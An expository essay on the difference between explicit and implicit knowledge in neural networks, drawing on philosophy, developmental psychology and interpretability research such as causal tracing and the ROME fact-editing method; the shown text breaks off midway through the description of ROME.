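# Explicit and Implicit Knowledge in Neural Networks, and Why the Difference Matters for Interpretability

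## How a database and a neural network hold the same fact

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. Most of these numbers are set by a training procedure, which adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The trained network can then name a capital city or translate a sentence, although it contains no list of capitals or dictionary that a person could open. Such knowledge is implicit, meaning that it affects what the system does but is not in a form that a particular user can readily use. Knowledge that is in such a form is explicit. The user may be a person, a program or another part of the same network, so the same knowledge can be explicit for one user and implicit for another. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, is largely an effort to make implicit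 knowledge explicit. Without it, people can check what a network has learned only by trying inputs and looking at the outputs.

A database and a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Both give the right answer when asked for the capital, but they differ in almost everything else a user might want to do with the fact.

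### The fact in a database

Wikidata and many other databases of general knowledge store facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The fact that Paris is the capital of France takes one line: France, capital, Paris. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), an introduction to the format by the web standards body W3C, describes the relation as running in one direction, from subject to object.

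A program reads the entry by submitting the same line with a blank in it. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), the current draft of the standard language for such queries, marks the blank with a question mark and allows it in any of the three positions. A program can therefore start from either of the two related things and find the other, even though the relation has a direction. If two lines of a query share a blank, the software looks for a value that fits both, which joins one entry to another.

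| Task | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the entry | France, capital, ?x | x = Paris |
| Query it in reverse | ?x, capital, Paris | x = France |
| Join it with the entry "Paris, river, Seine" | France, capital, ?x and ?x, river, ?y | x = Paris, y = Seine |

Correcting the entry is just as simple. If France moved its capital to Lyon, an editor would replace one word in one line. Every later query would use the new value, and no other entry would change.

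The database format does not depend on what "France" or "capital" stands for, and people supply the meaning by agreeing on a vocabulary. The database also holds only what someone has entered. When *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) compared the two ways of storing facts, Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun's French citizenship but not his American one.

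### The fact in a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). Each of the five words in this prompt is common enough to be a single token.

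The model then replaces every token with a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total at a position is the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the work of one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

*middle* = *x* + attention(*x*)

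*output* = *middle* + feed-forward(*middle*)

Here *x* is the stream as it enters the layer. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at the end the stream is the original vector plus everything the layers added.

Only the attention block moves information between positions. It contains several heads, each of which computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value it copies into the current position. In this way the vector above "is" can receive information from the vector above "France".

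The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of numbers, suppresses some of the results, and multiplies what remains by a second grid. *MemoryLLM* (2026) estimates that these blocks hold roughly two-thirds of a model's parameters. Much of the research on stored facts has focused on them.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the model usually outputs "Paris".

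Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed this process through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. They combined 15 countries with 15 phrasings of the question and applied the final scoring step after each layer to see which word was ahead. At layer 9 the country's name became noticeable at the last position, where attention heads had copied it from its place in the sentence. At layer 10 the capital overtook the country. The final layer then pushed the output away from the right answer, apparently because training penalises confident mistakes. When the researchers cancelled that effect, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the exact layers matter less than the fact that the network assembles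 "Paris" in steps while it processes the prompt.

Those steps use two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are stored in a file and stay the same for every prompt. The network computes the activations, including the whole residual stream, anew for each input. A prompt that contains a false claim shows the difference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which the text first claims that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Some attention heads push the output towards Warsaw, and others push it towards London. The network gets Warsaw from its weights, but the link between Poland and London exists only in the activations and is gone when a new prompt omits the false sentence.

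### Directions and interventions

To see where "Paris" is in the activations, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the model scores "France" with the vector (1, −1) and "Paris" with the vector (1, 1). The model computes a word's score by multiplying the first number in the residual stream by the first number in the word's vector, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the two results.

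Suppose the stream holds (3, −1) as it enters some layer. "France" scores 3 + 1 = 4 and "Paris" scores 3 − 1 = 2. The layer adds (0, 2), which makes the stream (3, 1). "France" drops to 2 and "Paris" rises to 4. If these were the only words in the vocabulary, the probability of "Paris" would rise from 12% to 88%.

The direction from (0, 0) through (1, 1) represents "Paris", and the score measures how far the stream extends along it. Neither number in the stream means "Paris" by itself, because the first counts equally towards both words and the second only determines which word scores higher. Real streams have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they have room for a great many directions. It is still an assumption that a network represents each property as a direction or a small set of directions. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that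 networks are highly nonlinear and may encode some properties in other ways, particularly in the earlier and middle layers.

Layer 10 of GPT-2 small does something close to the toy example. Lv and colleagues found that the output of its feed-forward block, scored on its own, favoured neither the country nor the capital, so the block looked irrelevant to both. Yet adding that output to the stream put the capital ahead. They then separated out the part of the output that merely strengthened or weakened what earlier components had written. Considering only the two words, the remainder pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity for the whole output was only 0.361, so the close match depends on that separation being fair.

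An intervention means changing an activation or a weight to see how the output changes. In the toy example, a researcher could let the layer finish and then set the second number back from 1 to −1. The answer would change to "France", so that number matters to the choice. Raising the first number from 3 to 5 would add 2 to both scores and leave the probabilities unchanged. Observation alone would show this difference between the two numbers less clearly.

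Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, intervened in this way on two older models, BART and T5. They wrote two texts about a row of beakers. The first ended with someone draining one beaker, and the second ended with someone draining another. They then replaced the first text's vectors for that other beaker with the second text's. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the models tended to continue as though both were. After the swap, 57.7% of BART's continuations and 75.4% of T5's fitted two empty beakers, up from 20.4% and 37.9%. Because the prompt supplied the facts, the experiment shows that activations can carry usable facts but does not show how weights store them.

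### Why the network's copy behaves differently

The file of weights for GPT-2 small contains about 117 million numbers, and none of them represents "Paris" on its own. Each weight multiplies an activation and has an effect only in combination with many other weights. The same weight is used to process prompts about cookery and prompts about football. Researchers call this distributed representation, and it applies to activations too. Davies and Khakzar explain that networks spread one feature over many neurons (individual numbers in the activations), and that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

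Facts don't correspond neatly to whole layers either. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that two models, each with about eight billion weights, need to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Most facts needed several layers, and for roughly four facts in five, a different set of layers could also produce the answer. It is unclear whether the models use these alternative sets when nobody intervenes in their processing.

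This makes correction hard, because there is no entry to change. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, the leading model of 2021, which completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", when he died in Wilmslow. The error may have come from a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near his birthplace, but there was no way to confirm this from the model or to tell what to repair. Researchers have since developed methods for editing single facts in the weights, but how well they work has to be tested by experiment, whereas the effect of editing a triple is known in advance.

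For a related reason, a network that can answer a query may not be able to answer its reverse. One of the attention heads that Lv and colleagues studied has weights that turn the vector for a country into something close to the vector for its capital. Weights that turn France into Paris don't necessarily turn Paris back into France. The network needs other weights for that, and it has them only if training happened to produce them. Training almost certainly did in this case, because many sentences on the web mention Paris and France in both orders. But the text about a minor politician's parents may mention them and the politician in only one order, so the network may not have learned the reverse.

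In a single pass through its layers, a network can join two facts only if it retrieves the first early enough to use it in finding the second. To complete "The river that flows through the capital of France is", it has to work out "Paris" and then use that to find "Seine". In GPT-2 small, the capital becomes the leading candidate at layer 10, which leaves one layer for the second step. If the weights that connect Paris with its river are in layer 6, that layer has already run by the time "Paris" is available. A larger model has more layers and may reach the first answer sooner. A model that writes "Paris" as part of its reply can read the word back as a new token and start again from the first layer. Either may be enough in practice, but neither works for every pair of facts, whereas a shared blank in a database query does.

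A database can also record that a relation has no answer. Wikidata, for example, explicitly lists Turing as having no spouse. A language model gives some probability to every token, and GPT-3 continued "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington". But the model covers relations that nobody thought to put in a database. Prompted with phrases about Turing's colleagues, GPT-3 correctly produced Gordon Welchman and Hugh Alexander, even though none of the major databases of the time had a "worked with" relation.

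In the 1980s and 1990s, two schools of AI and psychology disagreed about whether a system must contain a written rule in order to follow it. The symbolic school explained thought as the manipulation of symbols by rules, much as a query manipulates triples. The connectionists held that networks of simple units could do the same without written rules. In the best-known argument against the connectionists, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that someone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". They argued that a symbolic system has this property by construction, while the networks of the day lacked it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, recount the two usual replies, that specialised networks were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that people were less so. They argue that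 language models have since weakened the objection considerably, although a misspelling or a change of tone can still cause a model to make mistakes. In their view, rules describe well the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, but how far either contains symbols remains an open question. A network can therefore follow a rule that nobody wrote into it, but without a symbolic system's guarantee that the rule will hold in every case.

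GPT-2 small has the fact about Paris in some sense, but how accessible the fact is depends on who or what is using it. Layer 10 can use the word "France" at the last position with one more step of arithmetic. A researcher who knows the scoring vectors can see "Paris" pull ahead after that layer. A person with only the file of weights can see neither. A definition of explicit knowledge would have to specify what must be true of the network's copy of the fact for it to count as explicit, and for which of these three.

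## What counts as explicit knowledge

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used four main criteria for explicit knowledge: whether it is stored as a separate record, how much work it takes to extract, whether other processes in the same system can use it, and whether its owner can put it into words. These criteria give the same result in many everyday cases, but each is based on a different user of the knowledge, and the results can differ even for things much simpler than a neural network.

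### A record that others can read

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge as explicit when it is recorded in a medium separate from the agent that produced it and others can read, cite and revise it directly. Knowledge that exists only in a model's weights or activations is implicit. By this definition, the line "France, capital, Paris" in Wikidata is explicit knowledge, while GPT-2 small's version of the same fact is implicit.

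They list six properties that explicit knowledge has and that implicit knowledge lacks or has only weakly:

- Inspectable: a person or program can read it.
- Editable: someone can correct one piece of it without retraining a model.
- Composable: a user can join several pieces into a longer chain of reasoning.
- Transmissible: people can pass it to a different AI system, a newer model or another person.
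- Verifiable: a user can test it against new data.
- Attributable: it can carry a note of where it came from.

Weights have some of these properties to a degree. For example, anyone can copy a file of weights to another computer, but moving only the fact about Paris to a different model is much harder. GPT-3's mistake about where Alan Turing died shows why lacking attribution is a problem.

Gao and colleagues also want a record to contain more than a bare triple. Their unit of knowledge has five parts: the content, the form in which it is stored, the conditions under which it holds, its origin, and its status, which includes how confident anyone should be in it. Suppose a program that shops online for its user finds that a request sometimes times out after the user has submitted payment. Its record might contain advice to check the order history before trying again. The record would also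 include the conditions under which the advice applies and the past purchases that support it. Gao and colleagues require this detail because they want many AI systems to share one store of knowledge, and a system that inherits the advice needs to know when to rely on it.

The definition concerns the medium, so it excludes some things made from explicit knowledge. For example, a program can turn a document into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a model loads alongside its own. The adapter is not explicit, even though the document is, because nobody can directly read, cite or revise the adapter's contents. Gao and colleagues also distinguish a store of readable records from a store of vectors, even when an engineer can update both without retraining a model.

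A record can have all six properties and still be hard to use for some questions. A printed telephone directory with 100,000 entries in alphabetical order is an example. A reader who knows a name can find the number in about 17 steps by repeatedly halving the range to search. The same printed lines also show whose number it is, but a reader who has only the number may have to go through all 100,000 entries to find the name.

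### The cost of extraction

The philosopher David Kirsh argued in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that the less computation a particular creature needs to extract information from a representation, the more explicitly the representation encodes it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to do some arithmetic to tell which number the phrase means. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is also 5, and is less explicit still. Someone who had memorised the powers of five could answer at once, so explicitness depends on the user as well as the representation, and practice can increase it.

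Kirsh also proposed a threshold, counting information as explicit only if the user can extract it in constant time. Roughly, this means that the work doesn't grow with the size of the representation. The threshold seems too strict, because people take longer to understand longer sentences, so hardly any English sentence would be explicit about what it says. Even "Paris is the capital of France" would fail to state its content explicitly, which conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the word. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) offers a compromise that treats explicitness as a matter of degree but keeps a requirement about how the representation is structured.

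In 2020 Xu and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers a way to put a number on what a user can extract. The measure, usable information, replaces Kirsh's creature with a set of permitted predictors, V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the representation and Y is what the user wants to know. H_V(Y) is the average surprise when the best predictor in V predicts Y without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise when the best predictor has X as input. If a predictor gives the true answer a probability *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits. The difference between the two averages measures how much X helps the predictors in V predict Y.

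A small example shows how the measure differs from ordinary information. Two fair coin tosses give results A and B, each 0 or 1. The target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. Anyone who sees A and B and knows the rule can work out the target every time, so together they carry 1 bit of information about it in the ordinary sense.

Now we allow only linear predictors. A linear predictor multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*, and converts the score into the probability that the answer is 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*). This probability is above one half when the score is positive. Without the coins as input, its best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, for a surprise of 1 bit.

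Seeing the coins doesn't help the predictor. Write the constant as *c* and the multipliers for A and B as *u* and *v*. The two cases where the target is 1 get the scores *c* + *u* and *c* + *v*, which add up to 2*c* + *u* + *v*. The two cases where the target is 0 get *c* and *c* + *u* + *v*, which have the same sum. The predictor therefore can't give high scores to the first pair and low scores to the second. Any nonzero scores favor the right answer in some cases and the wrong answer in others. Because a confident mistake adds more surprise than a confident success removes, the best policy is still to score everything 0. The usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

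Suppose somebody adds the product A × B as a third input. The predictor can now use the score −5 + 10A + 10B − 20(A × B):

| A | B | A × B | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

Each correct answer now has a probability of 99.3%, so the average surprise falls to about 0.01 bits and the usable information rises to about 0.99 bits. Larger multipliers bring the usable information arbitrarily close to 1 bit. The product added no information in the ordinary sense, because A and B already determined it, but it supplied the result of a multiplication that the predictor couldn't do. Much of what a neural network does is similar. Its layers compute things that the input and the weights already determine, and put the results in a form that later layers can use with less work.

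The answer depends heavily on the choice of V. A neural network with one small intermediate layer can compute exclusive-or, so if V includes such networks, the two coins alone provide 1 bit. Researchers make this choice whenever they train a probe, a small predictor that reads a property from a network's activations. There is some reason to prefer linear predictors for transformers, because attention and feed-forward blocks both begin with a linear step, apart from some rescaling. The next block can therefore easily use whatever a linear predictor can find.

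By this criterion, activations can make information explicit without being a record of any kind. For example, the residual stream after layer 10 of GPT-2 small makes information about Paris explicit to a researcher who has the scoring vectors. But easy extraction shows only that a predictor could use the information, which may be true even if no part of the network uses it.

### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

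*Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) describes how information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith called this process representational redescription. It re-encodes knowledge built into one skill so that other processes in the mind can use it.

Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, argued that a simple division between implicit and explicit knowledge misses intermediate levels. At the implicit level, a child can run a procedure only as a whole. Other processes can't reach its components, and if two procedures share a component, the child's mind doesn't represent that they do. A first redescription produces a less detailed copy whose parts other processes can compare and link, while the original procedure remains available. The child is still unaware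 of this knowledge until a second redescription makes it available to consciousness. A third translates it into a common code that links, for example, spatial and linguistic versions of the same knowledge and is easier to put into words.

Karmiloff-Smith's evidence included a mistake that French children make after a period of speaking correctly. In French, "un mouchoir" means both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief", and children first use it correctly for both. Some later begin to say "un de mouchoir" when they mean "one", which no adult says, and later still they go back to "un mouchoir". She took the mistake as a sign that the children had unconsciously noticed that the same word had both uses, which they had previously stored as separate procedures. On her account, the correct speech before and after the mistake sounds the same but comes from different representations.

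The example also supports her claim that children redescribe what they have mastered, since they were already communicating successfully when the new form appeared. The evidence is indirect, however, because she had to infer the representations from what the children said.

Knowledge can be easy to use in one task but unavailable for a closely related one. Karmiloff-Smith found an example when she asked children between four and nine to balance wooden blocks one at a time on a narrow support. Some blocks were heavier at one end. The six- and seven-year-olds insisted on placing each block at its geometric centre, and so failed with the uneven ones. When she then asked the same children to build a house with the blocks, they balanced all of them. In her interpretation, they had a working skill based on the feel of the blocks and also a mistaken theory that things balance in the middle. They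 used the skill easily when building a house, but when balancing itself was the goal, the theory interfered.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the theory to neural networks in 1993. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (Abrahamsen, 1993), a commentary on their article, illustrates the theory with an imaginary child called Paloma, whose drawings follow the pattern they described. Paloma first learns to draw a person as one fixed routine. Later, when an adult asks for "a man that does not exist", she can leave out a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would say that she has acquired a new representation that divides the routine into separate parts.

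Abrahamsen suggests that Paloma may have no new representation. She already had concepts of legs and arms, and may have acquired a process that uses the concept of a leg to find the matching part of her old drawing routine. Carassa and Tirassa (1994) likewise argued that Karmiloff-Smith's model concerns how a system uses knowledge rather than how it represents it.

If a general-purpose process were responsible, all of a child's skills should become more flexible at about the same time, but Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill develops on its own schedule. Abrahamsen replied that the schedules look fairly similar, with the levels appearing at about three to four, five, and six to seven years of age in several areas. The disagreement also matters for networks. A vector in the residual stream might become available because an earlier layer writes it differently or because a later layer has learned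 to read it, and inspecting the vector alone wouldn't show which.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of their day modelled only the first part of the process. A network could learn a skill, but it didn't go on to redescribe what it had learned, as a child would. Karmiloff-Smith had made the same criticism to James McClelland, one of the leading connectionists, in 1987, when he had just presented a network that reproduced the order in which children learn to predict which side of a balance scale will go down. She told him that it addressed the implicit knowledge but not the redescription, which she considered more important. In *Representational Redescription*, McClelland (2021) accepted that standard networks don't explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

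McClelland saw a partial remedy in work with his former student Andrew Lampinen. In their system, one pattern of activations specifies the connection weights of a second network, and a third network translates between them. The pattern describes what the second network knows, and because it consists of activations, another network can transform it. Lampinen trained a network to turn descriptions of winning strategies for some games into descriptions of losing ones, and it could then do the same for other games. McClelland noted that Lampinen had set up the process himself, whereas children start redescribing on their own. He was writing before chatbots such as ChatGPT, so his verdict describes an older generation of networks.

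In *Learning & Labeling*, another reply to the 1993 article, Dennett (1993) welcomed the article's call for a model of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented". How much of this depends on language is disputable. Karmiloff-Smith regarded the ability to state one's knowledge as a by-product of redescription. But learning the word "leg" may help a child to pick out the leg in her drawing routine, in which case language would help to make knowledge available as well as reveal that it is available.

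### Putting knowledge into words

Many psychologists call knowledge explicit if the person who has it can state it when asked. This is why people usually describe a native speaker's knowledge of grammar as implicit. A child who has never had a grammar lesson can produce well-formed sentences without being able to say what a noun is. Psychologists reproduce the effect in the laboratory by training people on strings of letters that follow an artificial grammar. Some people can then sort new strings consistently but can't report a rule that accounts for their choices.

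Knowledge can be explicit even when it is hard to put into words. Someone who hears a noise behind a door may be able to point to its source and plan how to avoid it, but would struggle to describe its exact position. A dancer may have to perform a step to convey it, and a wavy line is far easier to draw than to describe. Some people can recall a telephone number only with a keypad, so a test that asked them to say the number without one would underestimate what they know.

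Putting information into words isn't enough to make it explicit either. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence, meaning that police officers whom other officers monitor also monitor officers. Most people can repeat it long before they can work out what it means, so by Kirsh's measure its content is not very explicit.

The result of a test can depend as much on how the question is asked as on what the person knows. Karmiloff-Smith compared two sets of experiments on children's knowledge of language. When experimenters asked directly whether "the" was a word, children didn't consistently say yes until they were seven or eight in some tasks and over eleven in others. In a different experiment, five-year-olds who had to repeat the last sentence of a story they had heard repeated the whole sentence, although they could have stopped at its last main clause. In her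 view, younger children could use the idea of a sentence to do something else, but couldn't yet reflect on such ideas directly.

Verbal report is an even weaker guide to language models, which learn from text that includes grammar books. A model may state the rule for subject-verb agreement correctly because it has seen it stated, so its answer doesn't show that its processing follows the rule when it chooses between "is" and "are". A person's fluent explanation is usually at least some evidence of what they can do, but a model may have learned its explanation and its behaviour from different parts of its training text.

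Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, warns against confusing whether a system contains an explicit representation of something with whether the system explicitly knows it. The human visual system processes much information that a person can never become conscious of. Some of it may be explicit to the next stage of visual processing, but the person can't report it.

### When behaviour fits a rule

Failing all four criteria doesn't make something implicit knowledge. A rubber band's behaviour fits the rule "if pulled, then stretch", but it would be strange to say that the band knows the rule. Attributing implicit knowledge to a network requires more than a sentence that correctly describes its behaviour.

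Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, approached the problem through Dennett's story about a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that the chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program represented this goal.

Cummins describes several ways a chess program could end up bringing its queen out too early. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and move on to the queen only if no other move looks good enough. If it judges moves by how aggressive they are, few will look good early in the game, and it will reach the queen too soon. The cause might also lie partly outside the program, if its tactics for controlling the centre are so poor that strong opponents regularly force it to bring out the queen to protect its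 knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, moving the queen is really the opponent's goal.

The program could also contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". Even then, Cummins denies that the program believes or knows that it should, because it merely carries out the instruction. In his view, a representation counts as knowledge or belief only if it is available as a premise in reasoning and can be revised in light of evidence. The instruction meets neither condition, although the program can reason from its representations of the pieces' positions. On an ordinary computer, the instruction may be written in a file, but the software that runs the chess program reads that file, and the chess program itself doesn't.

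Cummins therefore reserves "knowledge" for something close to Karmiloff-Smith's notion of availability, and calls the rest inexplicit information. In a 1990 paper, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a less demanding notion called tacit knowledge, which falls between explicit representation and mere conformity to a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's account and applies it to language models.

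Budding illustrates the problem using a network that tells cats from dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, and fit equally well the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. Testing the network on a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could rule out one description, but wouldn't identify what inside the network produces the answer. Davies's account requires an internal cause that corresponds to the rule.

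He sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must stand for something, as words do. Inputs that share a meaning must also share an internal property that determines how the network processes them. And a single mechanism must produce all the answers that follow the same pattern. Suppose a network answers "Paris" to several different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It may have tacit knowledge of the location if one mechanism produces all these answers, but not if it has stored a separate response to each question.

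Interventions can distinguish the two networks even if the networks always give the same answers. Changing the shared mechanism in one network should alter all its answers about the Eiffel Tower but none about the Brandenburg Gate. In the other network, which memorised the answer to each question separately, changing one stored answer should not affect the others.

Davies himself doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could meet the condition on inputs. The pattern of activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no common property to trigger a common mechanism. Budding instead requires only that the network give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings, because this can guide them through similar processing.

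Transformers may come closer to meeting the original condition than this suggests. They normally look up the same vector for a token wherever it occurs, and later layers mix in the context. The harder cases are descriptions that share almost no words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the tallest structure in Paris", because any common pattern for them would have to form inside the network.

Budding's main evidence that language models meet the condition on shared mechanisms comes from experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They changed weights in GPT-J so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually carried over to rephrased questions and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if the different phrasings share a mechanism. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng and colleagues'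 method had located the fact. The edits therefore show that different phrasings use some of the same machinery, but they are weak evidence about where the network originally stored the fact.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. She also notes that a fact might be spread over several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that most facts have more than one sufficient set of layers. This makes her point more pressing, because it is unclear whether two routes to the same answer should count as one mechanism.

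The three chess programs show how Davies and Cummins differ. Deleting the instruction about the queen would change play across many games, so the instruction is a good candidate for tacit knowledge, although Cummins wouldn't call it knowledge. The program that favours aggressive moves is less clear, because the same mechanism also governs moves that don't involve the queen. If strong opponents force the queen out, no mechanism in the program corresponds to the rule, so the program doesn't know the rule on either account.

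GPT-2 small's fact about Paris fares differently under each criterion, depending on the user and the test:

| Criterion | User | Test | Result for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate record | A person or program outside the model | Can the user read, cite and correct the fact directly? | No, because the weights contain no entry for it |
| Low cost of extraction | A stated set of predictors | How many bits of usable information do they get? | Probably a good deal after layer 10, for a linear predictor |
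| Availability | Other processes in the same model | Does changing the representation affect different tasks that need the fact? | Unknown from prompts that ask only for the capital |
| Verbal report | Someone who asks the model | Does the model state the fact? | Weakly, because it gives the right capital a low probability on average |
| Tacit knowledge (implicit) | None required | Does one change alter every answer that depends on the fact and spare the others? | Plausible, since one attention head helps to turn countries into capitals |

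## How facts are stored in weights and recalled

GPT-2 small's weights can turn "France" into "Paris", even though they contain no entry for Paris. The most influential account of how this works treats each feed-forward block as a memory that returns stored content when its input matches a stored pattern. Researchers have used this idea to look for facts inside networks and edit them, with more success at editing them than at finding them. Experiments with facts about invented people have also shown that a network can store a fact and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

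### Feed-forward blocks as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward block, with its two grids of numbers, as:

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the vector at one position, *K* and *V* are the two grids, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The block compares *x* with every key to get a score for each, multiplies each value by its key's score, and adds up the results. Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them from each prompt, whereas the keys and values here are fixed weights.

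In the earlier toy example, a layer added (0, 2) to the stream (3, −1), which put "Paris" ahead of "France". A block with two memories could do this. Suppose the first has the key (1, −1), which is the direction for "France", and the value (0, 0.5). Its score is 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 4, so it contributes 4 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 2). If the second has the key (−1, 1), its score is −4, which *f* sets to zero, so it contributes nothing.

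Geva and colleagues examined what keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. Keys in the first nine layers responded mostly to wording, while later ones responded mostly to topics.

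The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues scored each value against the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. It almost never was in the first ten layers, and in the later layers the rate rose to only about 3.5%, though that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Each layer's output also combines many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory.

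Most of the patterns in the study concern language, such as the word "part" following "in large", rather than facts about the world. The results are good evidence that the blocks match patterns and retrieve content, but they don't show that a fact such as France's capital occupies one memory. Researchers still use the formula. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, compares the original memories with *sparse autoencoders* (covered in a later section), which are extra networks that people train to make activations more readable.

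### Tracing a fact through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
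2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried information that the model needed. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect effect:

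indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer. Restoring vectors at the last token of the subject's name also had a strong effect, in much earlier layers. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

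They then checked whether early vectors had their effect through the feed-forward blocks. They froze those blocks in their corrupted state at the chosen token and restored the stream as before. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing attention instead did not produce this change. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers do something essential once the model has read the full name.

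Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recognise the Space Needle and add what the network has stored about it, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. Lv and colleagues found a different order in GPT-2 small, where the name of the country reached the last position before the capital became the leading prediction. The two studies used different models and methods, so networks may recall facts in more than one way.

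### Rewriting a fact

Causal tracing concerns activations, so to test whether the weights of the middle blocks store facts, Meng and colleagues changed those weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second grid of one block, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the whole pattern of scores entering that grid, so a fact need not belong to any single row.

Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME proceeds as follows:

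1. It runs the model on about 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the scores entering *W* at the last token. This average is the key, *k*\*.
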